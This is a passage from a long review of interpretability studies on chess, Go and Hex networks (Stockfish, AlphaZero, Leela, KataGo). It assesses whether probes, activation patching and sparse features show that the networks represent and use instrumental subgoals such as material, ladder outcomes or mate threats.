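Network B never calculates M. It outputs

v = tanh(0.2·ΔP + 0.6·ΔN + 0.6·ΔB + 1.0·ΔR + 1.8·ΔQ + K)

where ΔP is the difference in pawns, and the others are the differences in knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Suppose a player is a knight ahead and a pawn behind, and K is −0.3. Network A finds that M is 2 and outputs tanh(0.4 − 0.3), which is about 0.1. Network B adds 0.6, −0.2 and −0.3 and gets the same result.

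The two networks agree in every position, so a regression gives both a weight of 0.2 per point of material. A linear probe can't distinguish them either. Given network B's five differences, the probe would weight them by 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9 and add them up to get M, a total that the network never computes. Researchers could switch off M in network A and leave K alone, but they couldn't do this in network B because no single number there represents M.

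*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) compared 100,000 positions that Stockfish rated as clearly better for the player to move with 100,000 that it rated as clearly better for the opponent. The player to move was ahead in material in 61.5% of the favourable positions and 5.5% of the unfavourable ones. A hypothetical third network, C, outputs 0.5 for every favourable position and −0.5 for every unfavourable one without computing material.

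When the player is ahead in material, 92% of positions are favourable (61.5 out of 67), so network C's average output is 0.42. In the other positions, 29% are favourable (38.5 out of 133) and the average is −0.21. A linear regression would therefore give "ahead in material" a weight of 0.63, although network C's two possible outputs are only 1 apart. Adding more concepts to the regression corrects this weight only if they include whatever network C really uses. Press and Golubev likewise say that their method measures how well an idea distinguishes good positions from bad ones, without reproducing an engine's internal reasoning.

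None of the three networks aims at material, since all they do is predict results.

### Stockfish's neural network

Stockfish has included a neural network since version 12. The network has no policy head, and it is much smaller than AlphaZero's because it has to evaluate every position in an enormous search on an ordinary processor. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) studied version 14.1, which could evaluate positions with either the network or the handwritten formula, so they could compare the two within the same program.

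The network's piece values were roughly those given in chess books, and a little lower than the formula's. Pawns became more valuable relative to the other pieces towards the end of the game, when they are more likely to promote. But a weighted sum of the formula's terms explained less than half of the variation in the network's evaluation.

To rank the terms, Pálsson and Björnsson estimated each one's Shapley value, the average improvement in the fit from adding that term to every possible combination of the others. Material came first at 0.412, compared with 0.023 for mobility, 0.019 for king safety and 0.004 for threats. In the formula itself, the figures were 0.573, 0.035, 0.086 and 0.012. The second most important term for the network was one that lowers the score in endgames known to be hard to win despite an advantage, such as a queen against a rook. So material seems to count for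 less in the network's evaluation where it's less likely to produce a win. This bears on the fifth test, whether an aim disappears when it stops helping, but a network with no aims would make the same correction if it estimated the value of positions accurately.

Despite the low figure for king safety, Pálsson and Björnsson infer that the network has a better way to evaluate it, which the handwritten term doesn't capture. They looked at positions where the network and the formula differed on which side was clearly better. The formula often overestimated the danger from a rook or queen that could attack the king at once, and the network evaluated the attack more realistically. A low score for a concept can therefore mean that the researchers' definition is worse than the network's.

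They also probed the network at its input and after its first hidden layer, and every concept was easier to read after the layer. Material was easy to read in all phases of the game, while king safety and threats generally matched the formula's versions poorly. Yet in the positions they inspected by hand, the network was better than the formula at judging forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote, some of which take several moves to matter.

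The formula would need search to detect these threats. McGrath and colleagues had found similar tactical abilities in AlphaZero and, according to Pálsson and Björnsson, attributed them to the network learning a policy together with a value estimate. Stockfish's network learned them without training a policy, so a network that only scores positions can evidently detect threats several moves deep. For the first test, finding threats inside a chess network is therefore weak evidence that the network has a goal of acting on them.

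### How well probe accuracy tracks importance

One might expect a concept to be easy to detect with a probe if the network depends heavily on it. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) tested this in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* by retraining Stockfish's network without particular kinds of positions. For example, they trained one version without any positions in which only one side had a queen. Each retrained version then played 9,000 games against the normal one, and they measured the concept's importance by the drop in Elo rating.

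| Positions withheld from training | Drop in Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

Pálsson and Björnsson designed the last concept to be useless, and withholding it made no significant difference. Even withholding the queen had a modest effect. The network trained without positions where only one side had a queen valued queens about half a pawn lower than the normal network did, so it must have learned most of the queen's value from other positions.

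They then probed the normal network for the same six concepts. The correlation between a linear probe's accuracy on a concept and the drop in Elo from withholding that concept was 0.69, which they call moderate. With a small neural network as the probe, it was 0.73. The probes detected the queen concept most accurately and the useless pawn concept least accurately. Withholding the bishop pair lowered Elo about twice as much as withholding the knight pair, but the probes detected the two almost equally well. Someone with only the probe results would therefore have judged them equally important.

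Pálsson and Björnsson got better results by measuring how much a probe's accuracy dropped when they moved it from the normal network to the one that had never seen the concept. This drop had a correlation of 0.83 with the concept's importance for linear probes and 0.92 for neural ones. For the less important concepts, accuracy hardly changed, even though the second network had never had a chance to learn them. Subtracting the accuracy for an untrained network, the third control that Pálsson describes, brought no improvement.

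Each of these correlations is based on six concepts. With six data points, the standard 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.69 runs from about −0.3 to 0.96, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The contrast between bishops and knights doesn't depend on those figures.

Of these studies, the withholding experiment comes closest to testing whether a network uses what it has learned, but it tests training as a whole. It shows that a network plays worse if it never learns about positions where only one side has a queen, but it doesn't show which moves depend on that knowledge. Pálsson and Björnsson also acknowledge that leaving out these positions may have deprived the network of other, related knowledge.

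The same paper shows how a linear probe can fail. A network was trained to compress a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and then reconstruct it. It eventually did this almost perfectly, so the 32 numbers must have encoded whether White had a queen. Yet as training continued and the reconstruction improved, a linear probe on those numbers became less accurate at detecting the queen. A neural probe followed the real trend. The linear probe's falling accuracy suggested that the network was losing information, when it was only packing the information more tightly.

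### Concepts that fade in deeper layers

That experiment is a reason for caution about the fading material and threats terms in AlphaZero, and about a broader result from a larger network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They tested six themes that experts had labelled in a collection of positions: control of the centre, pawn play in the centre, knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge), open lines, and pawn advances on each side of the board.

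Lomasov and colleagues' better probes detected these themes with roughly 80–85% accuracy in the early layers, but typically only 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. Random guessing would score 50%. The researchers conclude that the network begins with concepts close to human ones and shifts towards "alien" representations as it gets closer to choosing a move.

The decline may be real and still not support that description. The late layers have to produce a move, and a network that has already used an outpost to find the right knight move no longer needs to represent the outpost. McGrath and colleagues explain the decline in material and threats this way. Not every human concept fades with depth, since mate threats and the simple piece count became more readable in AlphaZero. Lomasov and colleagues also tried a neural probe, which could have picked up more tightly packed information. Its performance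 declined too, but it did worse than the simple probes even in the early layers, so it is a poor check on them.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. The pieces move as usual, but memorised openings become useless. When probes trained on ordinary chess were applied to 240 Chess960 positions, their accuracy for knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4%, and accuracy for the other themes fell by a similar amount or less. Lomasov and colleagues take this as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns. An equally possible explanation is that the probes relied on features of ordinary positions and failed to transfer. The network's own fall in rating, from 2750 to near amateur level in Chess960, is better evidence for their view.

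On the first test, the study is mild evidence against these particular themes being instrumental subgoals. If the network chose a knight move in order to establish an outpost, one might expect that aim to stay readable until the network had settled on the move. But it could have largely settled on the move by layer 10. The study also didn't include material, mobility or threats, and nobody altered the activations to see whether the moves would change.

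### From reading a concept to showing its use

A probe can detect a concept in a network without showing how the network uses it. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022), a study of chess on smaller boards, gives the number of pieces as an example. People treat a difference in pieces as a rough guide to the result, but a probe that finds the difference doesn't show whether the network uses it that way.

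Researchers can try to test what depends on a network's representation of material by removing the direction a probe has found for it. Pálsson's review of attempts to remove concepts this way, most of them outside chess, gives two reasons why this is difficult. Probes often rely on properties that merely accompany the concept, so removing what a probe has found can leave some of the concept in place while damaging unrelated information. In some experiments, later layers also recovered part of what researchers had removed, because the method erased only what a linear probe could detect.

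*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) evaluates probe-based edits to the internal representations of a transformer that learned chess from sequences of moves. If an edit made such a network move a safe queen away as though it were attacked, that would be evidence that the network uses its representation of the threat. But players whose queen is attacked are often in other trouble too, so a probe trained on ordinary games might find a direction that partly represents a bad position in general. Adding that direction could then change the move for reasons unrelated to the queen.

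## Probing Go and Hex networks

Go has two natural candidates for instrumental subgoals, capturing the opponent's groups and keeping one's own groups safe. Researchers can't take concepts from a handwritten evaluation like Stockfish's, because Go has none, or from piece values, because its stones are all alike. A group with only one liberty is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move. Its owner usually rescues it, but *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) explains that a player who would lose little may do better to sacrifice the stones and play elsewhere. Like material in chess, the safety of a group helps a player win only in some positions.

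In Go, an eye is an empty area surrounded by stones of one colour. A group with two separate eyes is alive, which means the opponent can never capture it, because the opponent can't fill both eyes at once.

### Labels from rules and from comments

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, found labels for such ideas in the Go Teaching Ladder, an archive of games that volunteers reviewed move by move for weaker players. They collected 10,000 games and used the 9,524 played on full-size boards, which had 458,182 comments.

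They wrote rules to detect four patterns on the board: walls, cuts, eyes and single steps of a ladder. A wall is a line of at least four adjacent stones of one colour, and a cut is a move that stops the opponent from connecting two groups on the next turn. For vaguer ideas, they used the reviewers' comments, so a position counted as an example of "alive" if its comment contained that word. They chose the 30 most common Go terms and, for comparison, 60 ordinary words such as "the" and "looking".

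They then trained linear probes on each layer of two policy networks. One had learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and played at amateur level. The other was ELF OpenGo, an open-source program that learned by self-play. They measured a probe's accuracy as the chance that it scores a random position with the label higher than a random position without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1.

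The rule-based labels averaged 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for ELF OpenGo, while the Go terms from the comments averaged 0.68 and 0.70.

| Word in the comment | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack on a stone near a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko (a repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Wall | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Atari | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | 0.64 | 0.65 |
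| Alive | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Territory | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The rule-based patterns were easiest to read in the early layers, and the words in the middle and late layers. Ladders were the hardest of the four patterns to read in both networks. Tomlin and colleagues infer that the later layers encode abstract ideas similar to those people write about.

The low scores for "alive" and "territory" are weak evidence that the networks don't represent these things. Reviewers often don't mention an atari or an eye because both players can see it, so many positions are mislabeled. High scores can also be misleading. The ordinary word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than any Go term in the table except "pincer", presumably because it tends to appear in particular kinds of position.

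A successful probe for "alive" would come closer to the first of the five tests than a probe for "atari", because it would detect whether a group can survive future attacks. But like the mate-threat probe in chess, it would describe only the current position. The two networks' scores across words had a correlation of 0.97, although only ELF OpenGo had learned by playing to win. So a network can evidently acquire much of this information by copying people's moves.

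### A ladder move by move

Tomlin and colleagues' ladder rule checks only whether a group in atari can extend to exactly two liberties. It doesn't determine who wins the chase, which is what a player needs to know. Suppose a white stone has two liberties, one above it and one to its right, and Black also has a stone diagonally below it to the right. If Black plays above the white stone, White can extend to the right and have exactly two liberties, which satisfies the rule. But White can escape if another white stone lies in the path of the chase, and the rule doesn't check for one.

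1. Black plays above the white stone, which is now in atari.
2. White extends to the right. Black already occupies the point below the new stone, so the group has two liberties, one above the new stone and one to its right.
3. Black plays to the right of the new stone and puts the group in atari again.
4. White extends upwards from the new stone. Black's first move occupies the point to the left, so the group again has only two liberties.
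5. Black plays above the group, White extends to the right, and the pattern repeats.

The white group extends diagonally across the board in a staircase pattern. When it reaches the edge, it runs out of new liberties and Black captures all of it. But if White already has a stone in the ladder's path, called a ladder breaker, the group connects to it, gains extra liberties and escapes, leaving Black with many weak stones.

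Black therefore needs to know before starting whether there is a breaker, which may be dozens of moves away. A network playing Black could use look-ahead to play out the chase, or it could use a heuristic that only checks the current board for a white stone along the diagonal. In simple cases, both methods give the right answer.

### How Leela Zero reads ladders

In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), Haoxing Du investigated which of these Leela Zero does. Du chose Leela Zero over KataGo because it has no handmade input for ladders, only the positions of the stones and whose turn it is. Its largest network has 40 blocks. The activations after each block form 256 channels, each a 19-by-19 grid that matches the board.

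Du made 50 pairs of boards on which Black could continue a ladder. The boards in each pair were identical except that one had a ladder breaker. Leela Zero's policy head gave the continuing move a geometric mean probability of 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it. The network can therefore read simple ladders in a single forward pass.

To find the components responsible, Du ran the network on the board without a breaker and patched in activations from the board with one. The effect of each patch was

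(log p_patched − log p_without) / (log p_with − log p_without)

where p is the probability of continuing the ladder. An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the network responded as if the breaker were there.

Patching channel 118 in only the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9%, equivalent to lowering the probability of continuing from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The patch replaced 1,805 of the more than 3.6 million numbers in the network's blocks. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%. The early blocks had almost no direct influence on the output, so later blocks must have used the information from channel 118 to choose the move.

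Du also found channels whose activations looked as if the network was playing out the ladder, but changing those activations didn't affect the choice of move. Someone who looked only at the activations could easily have concluded that Leela Zero simulates the ladder.

The speed of the judgement is further evidence against simulation. Information in Leela Zero can travel at most two points in any direction per block, and the network registered the breaker about as soon as information from it could reach the ladder. A ladder takes four moves, two by each player, to advance one diagonal step. To simulate the chase at that speed, the network would have to play out eight moves per block, but each block has only two successive steps of computation. Du concludes that Leela Zero reads ladders using simple heuristics rather than internal search.

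Channel 118 doesn't depend on there being a ladder. When Du moved one black stone to end the chase, the policy output changed completely but the channel looked nearly the same. It seems to represent something like "there is a white stone along this diagonal", and other parts of the network must determine whether that matters. It also covers only ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. Two other researchers on the project, Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, found that the other directions each appear to have a similar feature.

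This is strong evidence that the network uses what it represents, which is the second test. On the first test, the result points to a heuristic, because the channel represents a fact about the board rather than the capture or escape that would follow. The separate features for each direction are also evidence against a general representation of whether a chase will succeed, although the later blocks could still combine them into such a representation.

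The experiment used only single stones as breakers. It also used only two starting lengths, because Leela Zero was much less accurate on shorter and longer ladders. Du suggests that long ladders are rare in training because players seldom play them out. Du also couldn't fully explain how channel 118 gets its information, because the 154 earlier components that seemed to matter accounted for only about 40% of its effect.

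Du used a version of the logit lens and found that the moves with the highest final scores already stood out by about layer 10. But Sandmann and colleagues point out that Du measured only how much each layer's output differed from the final one. That doesn't show whether the early layers rank captures, for instance, above quieter moves.

An expert Go player who commented on Du's post expected the network to count liberties by heuristics as well. Users had found positions where Leela Zero failed to detect that a large group was in atari, which a general counting method would have caught. The commenter had also seen a smaller network, trained only to predict human moves, produce activations that closely resembled predicted territory. Like the similarity between Tomlin and colleagues' two networks, this suggests that a network can learn to represent territory without being trained to win it.

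### Reading the outcome of a ladder with a probe

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, probed two other Go networks for the outcome of a ladder. They collected about 1.65 million ladders from human games, half of which the defender could escape. Both networks had ten blocks and had learned from a million games by strong human players. One network, like Leela Zero, used only convolutions, which combine information from neighbouring points. The other included three transformer blocks, which can move information across the whole board at once.

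Ju and colleagues froze each network and trained a small additional output to predict whether the defender would escape. Its predictions were right 59.15% of the time for the convolutional network and 80.01% for the one with transformer blocks, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. The outcome was therefore much easier to predict from the network with transformer blocks, which also withstood the cyclic-group attack better. In that attack, an adversary captures a ring-shaped group that the network wrongly evaluates as safe.

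This comes closer to the first test than Du's channel does, because a capture or an escape is an outcome a player might aim for. However, the researchers didn't test whether the network's moves depend on this information. They also show an example of one attention head connecting the first move of an escape to the threatened stones and the friendly stone they can reach. The researchers chose the position and the head to illustrate the point, so the example is only suggestive.

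### Interactions between stones in KataGo

In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) looked for combinations of stones that affect KataGo's value estimate, without choosing any concepts in advance. They selected ten stones on a board, removed them in every possible combination, and recorded the estimate for each of the 1,024 boards. They converted White's predicted chance of winning, p, into an advantage score, v = log(p / (1 − p)).

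The basic interaction between two stones is the part of their effect that neither has alone:

I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

Suppose White's score is 0 without either stone, 0.5 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second, and 1.5 with both. The interaction is then 0.7. For larger sets, the formula adds and subtracts the scores of all the smaller combinations in the same way. Zhou and colleagues also included interactions that take effect if any stone in a set is present. More than 90% of possible interactions had little effect, so a small share accounted for most of the estimate.

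The researchers then combined the interactions into scores for 50 sets of stones, which professional players had helped them mark. The professionals agreed with many of the scores. In one game, the network assigned a higher value to a white stone that protected four others than to a stone that did little. But some scores puzzled the professionals. One set of four white stones scored 1.34 in White's favour, while a set that shared three of those stones scored 1.71 in Black's favour. The professionals also co-wrote the paper, so their agreement isn't an independent check.

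Zhou and colleagues changed the board and measured the response, so their results show what affects KataGo's value estimate, at least on boards with some stones missing. A stone seems to raise the estimate when it protects other stones. As with material in chess, an accurate estimate would reflect this even if the network had no aim of keeping groups safe.

### Recent work on Go

There is little evidence from inside Go networks. Du's patching experiments cover a single pattern in a program whose development ended in 2021, and the other studies don't trace an internal representation to a move. Most work from 2025 and 2026 uses Go programs without examining their internals. For example, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo's predictions of who will own each point to map how contested the board is. The method that Press and Golubev applied to chess also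 finds concepts in Go, but it works from outside the network.

*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), a partial exception, trained a language model to predict the moves of human players of a given rank. The model did about ten percentage points better when given the activations from just before KataGo's output heads than when given KataGo's best moves as text. The activations therefore contain useful information that a list of good moves leaves out, but the experiment doesn't show what that information is.

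Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, tested how a network learns to capture and rescue groups. During self-play, they added a rule to the search that favoured capturing or rescuing a group in atari. The rule did not change the network's inputs or the reward for winning. After training, they switched the rule off and tested the program, with a short search, on positions that required a defensive move.

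A program trained without the rule found a correct move in 0.6% of these positions, compared with 33.8% for one trained with it. In the second program, the probability that the network gave to good captures and rescues rose from 0.3% to 24%, so the network had learned to favour these moves by imitating the search. It had learned only part of what the rule provided, because the program found a correct move 99.6% of the time when the researchers switched the rule back on.

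Li and colleagues tested what kind of knowledge this was in Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row. On shapes like those in training, the network that had trained with a similar rule did 17.3 percentage points better than one that had trained without it. On new kinds of shapes, the advantage was only 1.3 points. The researchers conclude that the network had learned particular patterns rather than a general rule. A network that aimed to stop the opponent's threats should have done better on unfamiliar shapes, provided it could recognise the threats. But Li and colleagues didn't repeat this test in Go, and their Go networks were very weak, with only four blocks and about 1,300 games of training.

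### Reading and using concepts in Hex

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) tested both what an AlphaZero-style Hex program's network represents and what the program does. In Hex, players take turns filling hexagonal cells. Black tries to connect the top and bottom of the board, and White the left and right. There are no captures or draws.

The simplest of the nine concepts is the bridge, a pair of non-adjacent stones of the same colour that share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can fill the other and connect the stones. A bridge is therefore an intermediate outcome that helps the player win, and the player can complete it in two ways.

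To test whether the network represents a concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards with and without it and trained a linear probe on each layer. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which kept all the information but destroyed the shapes that matter in Hex. The probes did better on the real boards, so the network had made the concepts easier to read than they would be from an arbitrary arrangement of stones.

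To test whether the program uses a concept, the researchers built 100 boards on which it would lose unless it used that concept. In the bridge test, the opponent plays in one of the bridge's two empty cells, and the program must immediately play in the other. By the end of training, the program reliably passed the tests for all seven concepts that help a player connect stones.

The program started to pass the tests using search before its policy network could pass them alone. It also began to improve on the tests before the probes became more accurate, except for two ladder-related concepts that probes could detect easily from the start. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the search discovers how to use a concept by trying moves, and that the network then learns to represent it by imitating the search. So a program can use a bridge to win even if its network doesn't yet represent bridges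 in a form that a linear probe can read.

The layer at which a concept was easiest to detect depended on the concept's role in the position. Probes detected a bridge best in the final layers if completing it would win the game at once, and in the middle layers if it was useful but not enough to win. The final layers may emphasise what matters for the next move, but Lovering and colleagues also suggest that an immediate win may take more layers to detect because it depends on the whole board.

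These results address the first two tests better than a probe alone would, but they don't connect the two tests. The researchers didn't change the program's representation of a bridge to see whether it would then fail to complete the bridge. They also acknowledge that a program could pass all the tests for connecting stones by blocking the opponent's nearly finished chain, though it would still need to find the right cell.

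The program did worse on the two concepts about where not to move. One of these is the dead cell, an empty cell that can't affect the result, whoever fills it. Even at the end of training, the program wasted moves on such cells in 25% of the tests. It also often failed to finish games it had already won. In one position, it had three bridges that together guaranteed a win, but in 49 of 100 continuations it took more moves than necessary.

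The program often plays elsewhere when the win is already certain and completing a bridge at once no longer matters. Its value estimates for almost all moves in that position were close to 1, the value of a certain win. This gave the search little basis for choosing between moves, whether or not the network had ever represented completing the bridge as an aim. The behaviour therefore doesn't show that the network dropped an aim that had stopped helping, as the fifth test requires.

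## Finding features in chess networks without choosing the concepts first

A probe can detect only the concepts researchers train it to detect. This is a particular problem for subgoals, because nobody knows in advance what form an aim such as "keep the queen safe" would take inside a network, or whether the network represents chess in terms of such ideas at all. Unsupervised methods, such as those that find sparse features, look for patterns in the activations without a predefined list of concepts.

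McGrath and colleagues tried an early version of this on AlphaZero by breaking its activations into a small number of recurring patterns. Some were easy to recognise, such as the squares the opponent's pieces can reach, but according to Press and Golubev, most in later layers remain unexplained. More recent studies use sparse autoencoders, which learn features that are mostly inactive. *Position* (2025) recommends these tools for discovering unknown concepts and explains that this sparsity often leads each feature to capture a single simple concept. Monroe and colleagues report features for forks and pins in their chess networks, along with less familiar patterns.

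### Replacing Leela's layers with sparse features

The most detailed study of this kind is by Lin and colleagues, who released it in April 2026. Each of Leela's layers has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each square separately. Lin and colleagues trained a sparse substitute for both parts of every layer, using positions from games on the website Lichess.

The substitute for a feed-forward part computes

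z = TopK(W₁x + b₁), y = W₂z + b₂

where x is the 1,024 numbers that enter the part at one square, and z is a list of 16,384 feature activations. TopK keeps the 30 largest and sets the others to zero. The second step adds up the directions of the active features to approximate the original output, y.

The substitute for attention also has 16,384 features per layer, each of which moves a single number between squares. Its activation at square i is

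zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w·xⱼ)

where w·xⱼ is what the feature reads at square j, and Aᵢⱼ is how much of it reaches square i. Researchers can therefore see both where such a feature is active and which squares made it active. For example, one feature is active on squares that a bishop can reach and gets its input from the bishop's own square.

The substitutes reproduce more than 60% of the variation in each part's output, but not all of it, and they do worst on attention in the middle layers. Lin and colleagues intervene on a feature by changing the activations of the original network, so the information the substitutes miss stays in place. Their analysis can't show what that information does.

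Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature responded to one kind of situation. Feed-forward features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73, and single neurons 2.05. Lin and colleagues also wrote rules for 21 features and checked each one against up to 1,000 activations. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall is the share of cases fitting the rule that activate the feature.

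| Category | Where the feature should be active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces | On an opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Movement | On squares the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Board relations | On squares an opponent's rook covers along its row | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Captures | On pieces the player's pawns can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Tactics | Where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
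| Tactics | Where the player's queen or rook can give check | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Chosen move | On the square where the network's top move lands | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Value | On every square, if the predicted result is above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |

The simple features match their rules almost perfectly, while the tactical ones are harder to describe. Lin and colleagues label the feature in the sixth row "checkmate target", but their rule tests only for check, and about a third of the activations don't satisfy even that. A plausible explanation for low recall is that the network divides a concept more finely than the rule does, with separate features for different kinds of mate threat, but the recall figure alone doesn't show this.

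### A checkmate in one move

To find which features lead to a particular move, Lin and colleagues remove each active feature's contribution in turn and measure how the move's probability changes. They keep the 200 features with the largest effects, remove each of these again, and connect it to any later feature whose activation changes by more than 10%. They call the resulting network of features a reasoning pathway.

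In their main example, White can give checkmate at once with Qxh7+. This notation means that the queen captures on h7 and gives check, where h is the column (labeled a to h) and 7 is the row (numbered 1 to 8). White's queen on h3 has a clear path to Black's pawn on h7. Black's king can't capture the queen there because White's bishop on d3 also attacks h7. Black's rook on f7 can't capture it either, because Black's own knight on g7 is in the way.

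Leela without search gave Qxh7+ a probability of only 28.8%. It gave the highest probability, 35.8%, to fxg7+, in which a pawn captures the knight, and 26.1% to Qxd7, another queen capture. This failure is unusual, since the same network solved 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles.

Lin and colleagues first examined the bishop's support. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information from the bishop's square to h7. Cutting this connection in all three lowered the probability of Qxh7+ from 28.8% to 23.4%. Steering the features with α = −2 lowered it to 0.7%, but part of that drop may reflect general damage, because a value of −2 replaces a feature's contribution with its opposite rather than just removing it.

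The next intervention made h7 look defended. The feature for squares covered by an opponent's rook was active on g7, where the knight blocks the rook, but not on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation from g7 to h7, the probability of Qxh7+ fell to 9.3%. Several later features on h7 also weakened or disappeared, including one for queen checks supported along a diagonal. Because the feature already had this activation strength on g7, the intervention is less likely to have disrupted the network in general.

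This is good evidence on the second of the five tests, whether the network uses what it represents, because the move became less likely, as the feature's content predicts. However, the feature represents a fact about the board. Both a heuristic against putting the queen on a defended square and an aim of keeping the queen would produce the same response.

The third experiment concerned White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate. Removing the pawn from the board raised the probability of Qxh7+ to 91.7%, and leaving it there but removing the feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6%. The similar results confirm that the feature represents the pawn, but they don't explain why the pawn affects the probability of the move.

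Lin and colleagues propose that the network overvalues defence. The pawn protects the queen on h3. Without the pawn, a feature that tracks whether the queen is protected in an exchange becomes 37% weaker, and the network favours moving the queen. They also argue that the pawn's absence makes g7 look more exposed to an attack on White's king, which counts against fxg7+.

The measured effects are too small to support much of this account. Directly suppressing the queen-exchange feature raised the probability of Qxh7+ by only 3.6 percentage points, while removing the pawn raised it by about 63. Copying the feature for threats to the king onto g7 lowered the probability of fxg7+ from 35.8% to 32.6%, while removing the pawn lowered it to 0.3%. The account also predicts that the other queen move, Qxd7, becomes more likely without the pawn, but its probability fell from 26.1% to 0.6%.

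The remaining finding is that a pawn strongly influenced whether the network chose the checkmate, even though the pawn was irrelevant to it. This fits a heuristic better than an instrumental subgoal of protecting the queen in this position, because protecting the queen stops mattering once White can end the game. But this is one position, and establishing whether Leela overvalues defence more widely would require evidence from many others.

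### Rival moves with separate features

Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential features for the network's first and second choices in many positions. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either set.

| Positions | Average overlap | Approximate number shared out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 7.05% | 13 |
| One move is clearly preferred | 1.63% | 3 |
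| The two moves are close | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves use the same piece | 13.7% | 24 |
| Features chosen at random | 0.17% | Fewer than 1 |

The effects of features for different moves are also mostly separate. In positions with a clear favourite move, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, but changed those for the rival move by only 1.8%. Lin and colleagues conclude that Leela evaluates candidate moves in parallel.

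This is relevant to the fourth test, because a network that aimed to save its queen should use some of the same features for every move that rescues it. The low overlap is only weak evidence against such shared features. The top two moves often serve different purposes, and a single shared feature could matter a great deal without raising the overlap much. Leela's design also favors separate features for different moves, because the policy head scores each move using only the squares where it starts and ends. Comparing moves that all rescue the same piece would be a better test.

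### Facts, available moves and aims

None of the 21 features with a written rule clearly represents an aim. The piece, movement and board-relation features describe the current position. The capture features and most of the tactical ones describe moves available to one side or the other. The features for the chosen move represent where a piece will go but not the move's purpose, and the value features reflect the predicted result.

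The feature for the opponent's mate threats comes closest to a subgoal, because a player who detects such a threat usually has to stop it. But its label, like that of AlphaZero's mate-threat probe, describes the threat rather than the safety a move would bring about.

In one of Lin and colleagues' additional examples, the opponent's queen and rook threaten checkmate on h7, and Leela finds a knight move that stops it. In layer 13, a feature on h7 carries the information that the knight can defend this square. In layer 14, another feature passes information from h7 to the square where the knight will land. The network therefore seems to represent a consequence of the move, that the knight will defend h7, and to use it in choosing the move. This partly meets the first two tests. To meet the fourth, the same feature would also have to make the network more likely to choose other moves that defend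 h7, but Lin and colleagues describe it only in terms of the knight.

In another example, the network sacrifices a knight on g6, and features for a rook attack on h4 are active even though the rook cannot give checkmate there until a later move. This agrees with the evidence of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found by patching.

The list contains no aims, but this shows little about the rest of the network. The two kinds of substitute have 491,520 features in total, and rules about the current board would tend to miss an aim even if one of these features represented it. Suppose a feature stands for "save the queen". It would be active in many positions where the queen is under attack, so a researcher might label it "attacked queen". But it would be inactive when sacrificing the queen wins, so the feature and the rule would disagree in those positions.

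Low recall could therefore be a clue to what a feature represents. The feature for the opponent's mate threats is active in only a tenth of the cases that fit its rule. If the other cases were mostly positions where the player can ignore the threat and win first, the feature would depend on whether defence is useful. The other cases may instead just be different patterns of pieces, which is Lin and colleagues' explanation. Lin and colleagues don't report checking which kind of position these cases are.

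### Concepts from planned lines

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) search for directions in AlphaZero's activations that each correspond to an instrumental goal, such as capturing a particular piece or controlling more of the board. They assume that each of AlphaZero's plans has such goals on the way to a win or draw, and that similar plans share them.

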